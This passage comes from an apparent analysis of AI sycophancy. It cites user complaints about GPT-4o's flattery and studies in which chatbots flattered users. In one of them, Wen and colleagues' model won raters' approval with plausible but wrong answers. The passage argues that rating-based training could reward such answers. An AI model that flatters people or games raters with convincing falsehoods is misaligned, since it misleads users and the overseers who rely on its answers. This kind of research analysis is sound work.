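The optimistic evidence is strongest for flattery that people can notice. Users complained about GPT-4o because its praise was obvious, and users of Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot could tell it was less useful. People have less protection against plausible wrong answers they can't check. The model in Wen and colleagues' study won its raters' approval with such answers. A more capable model will probably produce more convincing wrong answers, and people will ask it harder questions. If user ratings remain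 the main reward, training could push toward such answers without users liking the model any less.
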